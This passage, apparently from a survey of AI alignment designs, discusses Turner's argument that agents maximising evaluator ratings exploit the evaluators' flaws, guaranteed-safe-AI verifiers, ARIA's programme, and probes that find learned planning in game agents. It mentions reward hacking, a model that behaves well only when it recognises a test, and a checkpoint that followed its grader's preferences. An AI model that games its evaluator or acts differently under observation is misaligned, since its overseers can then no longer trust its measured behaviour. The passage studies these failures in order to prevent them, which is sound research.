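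Byrnes answered that a hidden planner inside the world model is unlikely and that designers could guard against one. His main worry is that even if every part performs its function, the system will produce a harmful plan because the critic rates it highly. Engineers who know where the critic is know where to intervene, but not what to change. Byrnes proposes an approach for such agents in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, but says he has no strong reason to think it would work or to think it wouldn't.

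### Turner's case against optimising evaluations

In 2022, Turner argued against explicit-objective designs in which an agent searches for the plan that some evaluator will rate most highly. He thinks such an agent is aimed at the wrong thing even if its training succeeds completely. For example, if designers want diamonds and build an agent that seeks high ratings for diamond production, the agent is aimed at ratings rather than diamonds.

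He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard-working, and consults a mental model of her to find them. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that bring her son near him. As the second child grows cleverer, he finds this flaw in her ratings and then many others, because the plans that exploit them are rated highest. The first child has no reason to look for such flaws.

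The argument holds even if the evaluator is a mathematical function that no one can tamper with, because the agent would still search for inputs that the evaluator overrates. Turner expects the same failure with goals much simpler than human values, such as planting flowers, provided that the agent is very capable and can choose among a huge range of real-world plans. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent.

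Turner makes exceptions for small sets of actions and for evaluators that simply approve a few plans chosen in advance. He also doesn't object to comparing options. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but isn't searching all possible plans for the one with the highest rating. In Turner's preferred design, values influence which plans the agent thinks of and how it improves them. He argues that these values don't have to be perfect, because the agent isn't searching for their mistakes.

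Shah objected that designers would still have to get those values into the agent. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for a plan that produces pictures, it may come to value pictures, and will then pursue them as competently as the other agent pursues ratings. Considering only two or three plans is no safer in itself, since the safety depends on how the agent came up with them. An evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

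Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent repeatedly alters a plan and keeps the changes that its diamond evaluation favours. Shah thought this looked like the design Turner was warning against. Turner answered that the two designs differ in what training has taught the agent to propose. An agent rewarded for making diamonds learns to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings also learns to think of plans for fooling the evaluator. Shah agreed that training history would matter, but said Turner then needed to explain what history would produce the right values.

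Another reader argued that designers can't always avoid planning against a learned value model, because some new tasks have no behaviour to imitate and are too expensive to practise in the real world.

The results on overoptimisation support Turner's argument where an agent searches widely among many kinds of plan. They support it less for a planner like the racing car's, which compared 15 sequences at a time. The argument also doesn't show that ordinary trained policies are safer. The late o3 checkpoint followed its grader's preferences closely, though nobody had given it an evaluator to consult.

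### Guarantees that hold within a model

Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and colleagues want developers to support safety claims for powerful AI systems as engineers do for bridges and aircraft. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Tests of an AI system can miss rare failures, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

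The proposed *guaranteed safe AI* approach pairs an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, each of which can be weak or strong. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a violation.

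| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can read | a model proven to be a sound simplification of physics |
| Specification | a sentence that an opaque AI interprets | a comprehensive formal definition written by hand |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proof short enough for people to check |

For the tidying robot, the specification might require that the chance of its arm hitting someone stays below one in a million per hour. The verifier blocks any proposed movement that it cannot prove meets this limit. The robot could be a trained policy that no one understands. Formal guarantees are therefore not unique to agents that plan with explicit objectives, because the explicit parts can be outside the agent.

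Unlike a utility function, a specification must also be something a system can satisfy completely. Once the robot's movement meets the limit, the specification doesn't favour pushing the score further, which removes some of the pressure that produces overoptimisation. But the robot may still be maximising something else, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a strong planner can exploit a specification that is only roughly right.

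The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of one in a thousand per step guarantees only a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error. Raising that to 99.9% would require an error rate of about one in a million.

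People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The robot's arm would then have to be safe whether the owner stepped left, stepped right or stood still. The verifier will block more harmless movements as the range widens.

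They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that an AI would need an accurate model to carry out a dangerous plan reliably. That shows that a good enough model can exist, but not that people could write or check it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a different objection, from the theory of computation. It proves that, for a non-trivial set of dangerous programs, no algorithm can block every program in the set and let every other program run. A finite blacklist can't even block every program in the set. But the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can block everything it fails to prove safe, including many harmless plans, so it doesn't have to separate safe from dangerous perfectly. Safety guarantees therefore remain possible, but the theorem doesn't show how useful the approved plans would be.

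### What verification has achieved so far

Dalrymple set up a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as the control of physical systems, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway.

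The programme revised its plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and that it now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

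The tools are meant to let AI systems do the laborious part of verification. An AI might search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For a power grid, this could be a quantity that falls at every step until the grid is stable. A small trusted program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Ammann notes that people must then examine the specifications and assumptions especially carefully, because the proof can't show that these are right.

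Software is much easier to specify than a household. Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots among their examples, but their specification for one is in ordinary words, such as ensuring that no harm comes to people. In discussing how to turn learned skills into verified code, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother as she does. Judging whether a room suits its owner seems closer to recognising a face. The same paper also says that sound simplifications of physical laws are hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a checkable symbolic version of their world model as they learn, but this is a research agenda, not a finished system.

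Proofs about software can also fail if they assume the hardware behaves as expected. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest extending verification down to sensors and chips, and using hardware that reveals tampering.

### Policies that learned to plan

Training can turn a planner into a trained policy, although the comparison treats them as different kinds of system. AlphaZero trains its policy network to predict how often the tree search tried each move. If the search tried one move 80 times and another 20 times, training pushes their probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2. The network gradually learns to choose good moves without the search, as AssistanceZero did when Laidlaw and colleagues turned its search off.

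Wang and colleagues also describe systems that train a policy on experience simulated by a world model and may never use that model after deployment. The policy can still have the world model's biases, and engineers can no longer correct them by replacing the world model.

Some of these policies appear to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its usual tree search. In one test, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the network's internal activity for a single square from the altered position into the original. This had an unusually large effect on the network's chosen move when the square was where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's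 reply.

They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A *probe*, a small model trained to read information from a network's activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results cover positions where Leela's output favoured a single line of play, so they show that it looks ahead but not that it compares many possible lines.

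Leela had learned from a search, but a network can also learn to plan without one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level impossible. The agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and had memory but no world model or search program.

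The researchers trained probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for moves the agent had not yet made. The researchers could make the agent follow a different plan by altering the corresponding activity, so the agent was using what the probes had found. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

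These policies have some of the disadvantages of both designs, because they can pursue a goal through new sequences of actions and engineers have no separate value model to inspect or replace. Both teams found representations of future moves, which are easier to test for than a stored objective. Neither result shows where such a network stores its goal, or whether it represents the goal separately.

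### The design of today's strongest systems

The strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 are trained policies. They are language models shaped by reinforcement learning, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Ammann cites a test in which one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that might have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

No planner with a separate value model competes with trained policies across the range of work they do. Planners do well at games and at controlling some robots, where they can learn to predict the results of their actions well enough. LeCun expects planners to overtake language models eventually, but ARIA is relying on trained policies, having decided to stop developing specialised systems and build tools for general models instead.

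Developers can still add explicit parts to a trained policy, such as a value model that picks the best of several answers or a program that blocks forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues point out that a blocking program can limit what a system does without showing that the underlying model is sound.

The table compares five designs against a policy that is trained on a learned reward model and deployed without that model. "Moved" means the failure can now arise in another component or at another time. Most entries rest on arguments or small experiments.

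| Design | Value model wrong in ordinary cases | Overoptimisation | Wrong goal in a trained network | Tampering | Steering what it learns about values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a fixed utility function on world states | Unaffected, but often easier to correct | Moved from training to run time | Moved to the critic and proposal network | Reduced, if it infers the state of the world well | Removed until someone updates the function |
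| Assistant that plans with beliefs about a person's goals | Reduced, if its prior includes the truth | Moved to errors in its prior and its model of people | Moved to the networks that supply its beliefs | Reduced, if it treats feedback as fallible evidence | Reduced, if its prior and update rule are sound |
| Language agent with a written goal | Moved to the model's interpretation of the text | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
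| Scientist AI used as a predictor with a guardrail | Moved to the definition of harm | Reduced, because no planner searches against it | Reduced, if the assumptions of its safety argument hold | Reduced, if training ignores the effects of its answers | Reduced, if training ignores the effects of its answers |
| Any AI behind a formal verifier | Moved to the specification | Reduced, because the system can fully satisfy the specification | Reduced for harms the specification covers | Moved to sensors and hardware outside the proof | Unaffected, unless the specification covers it |
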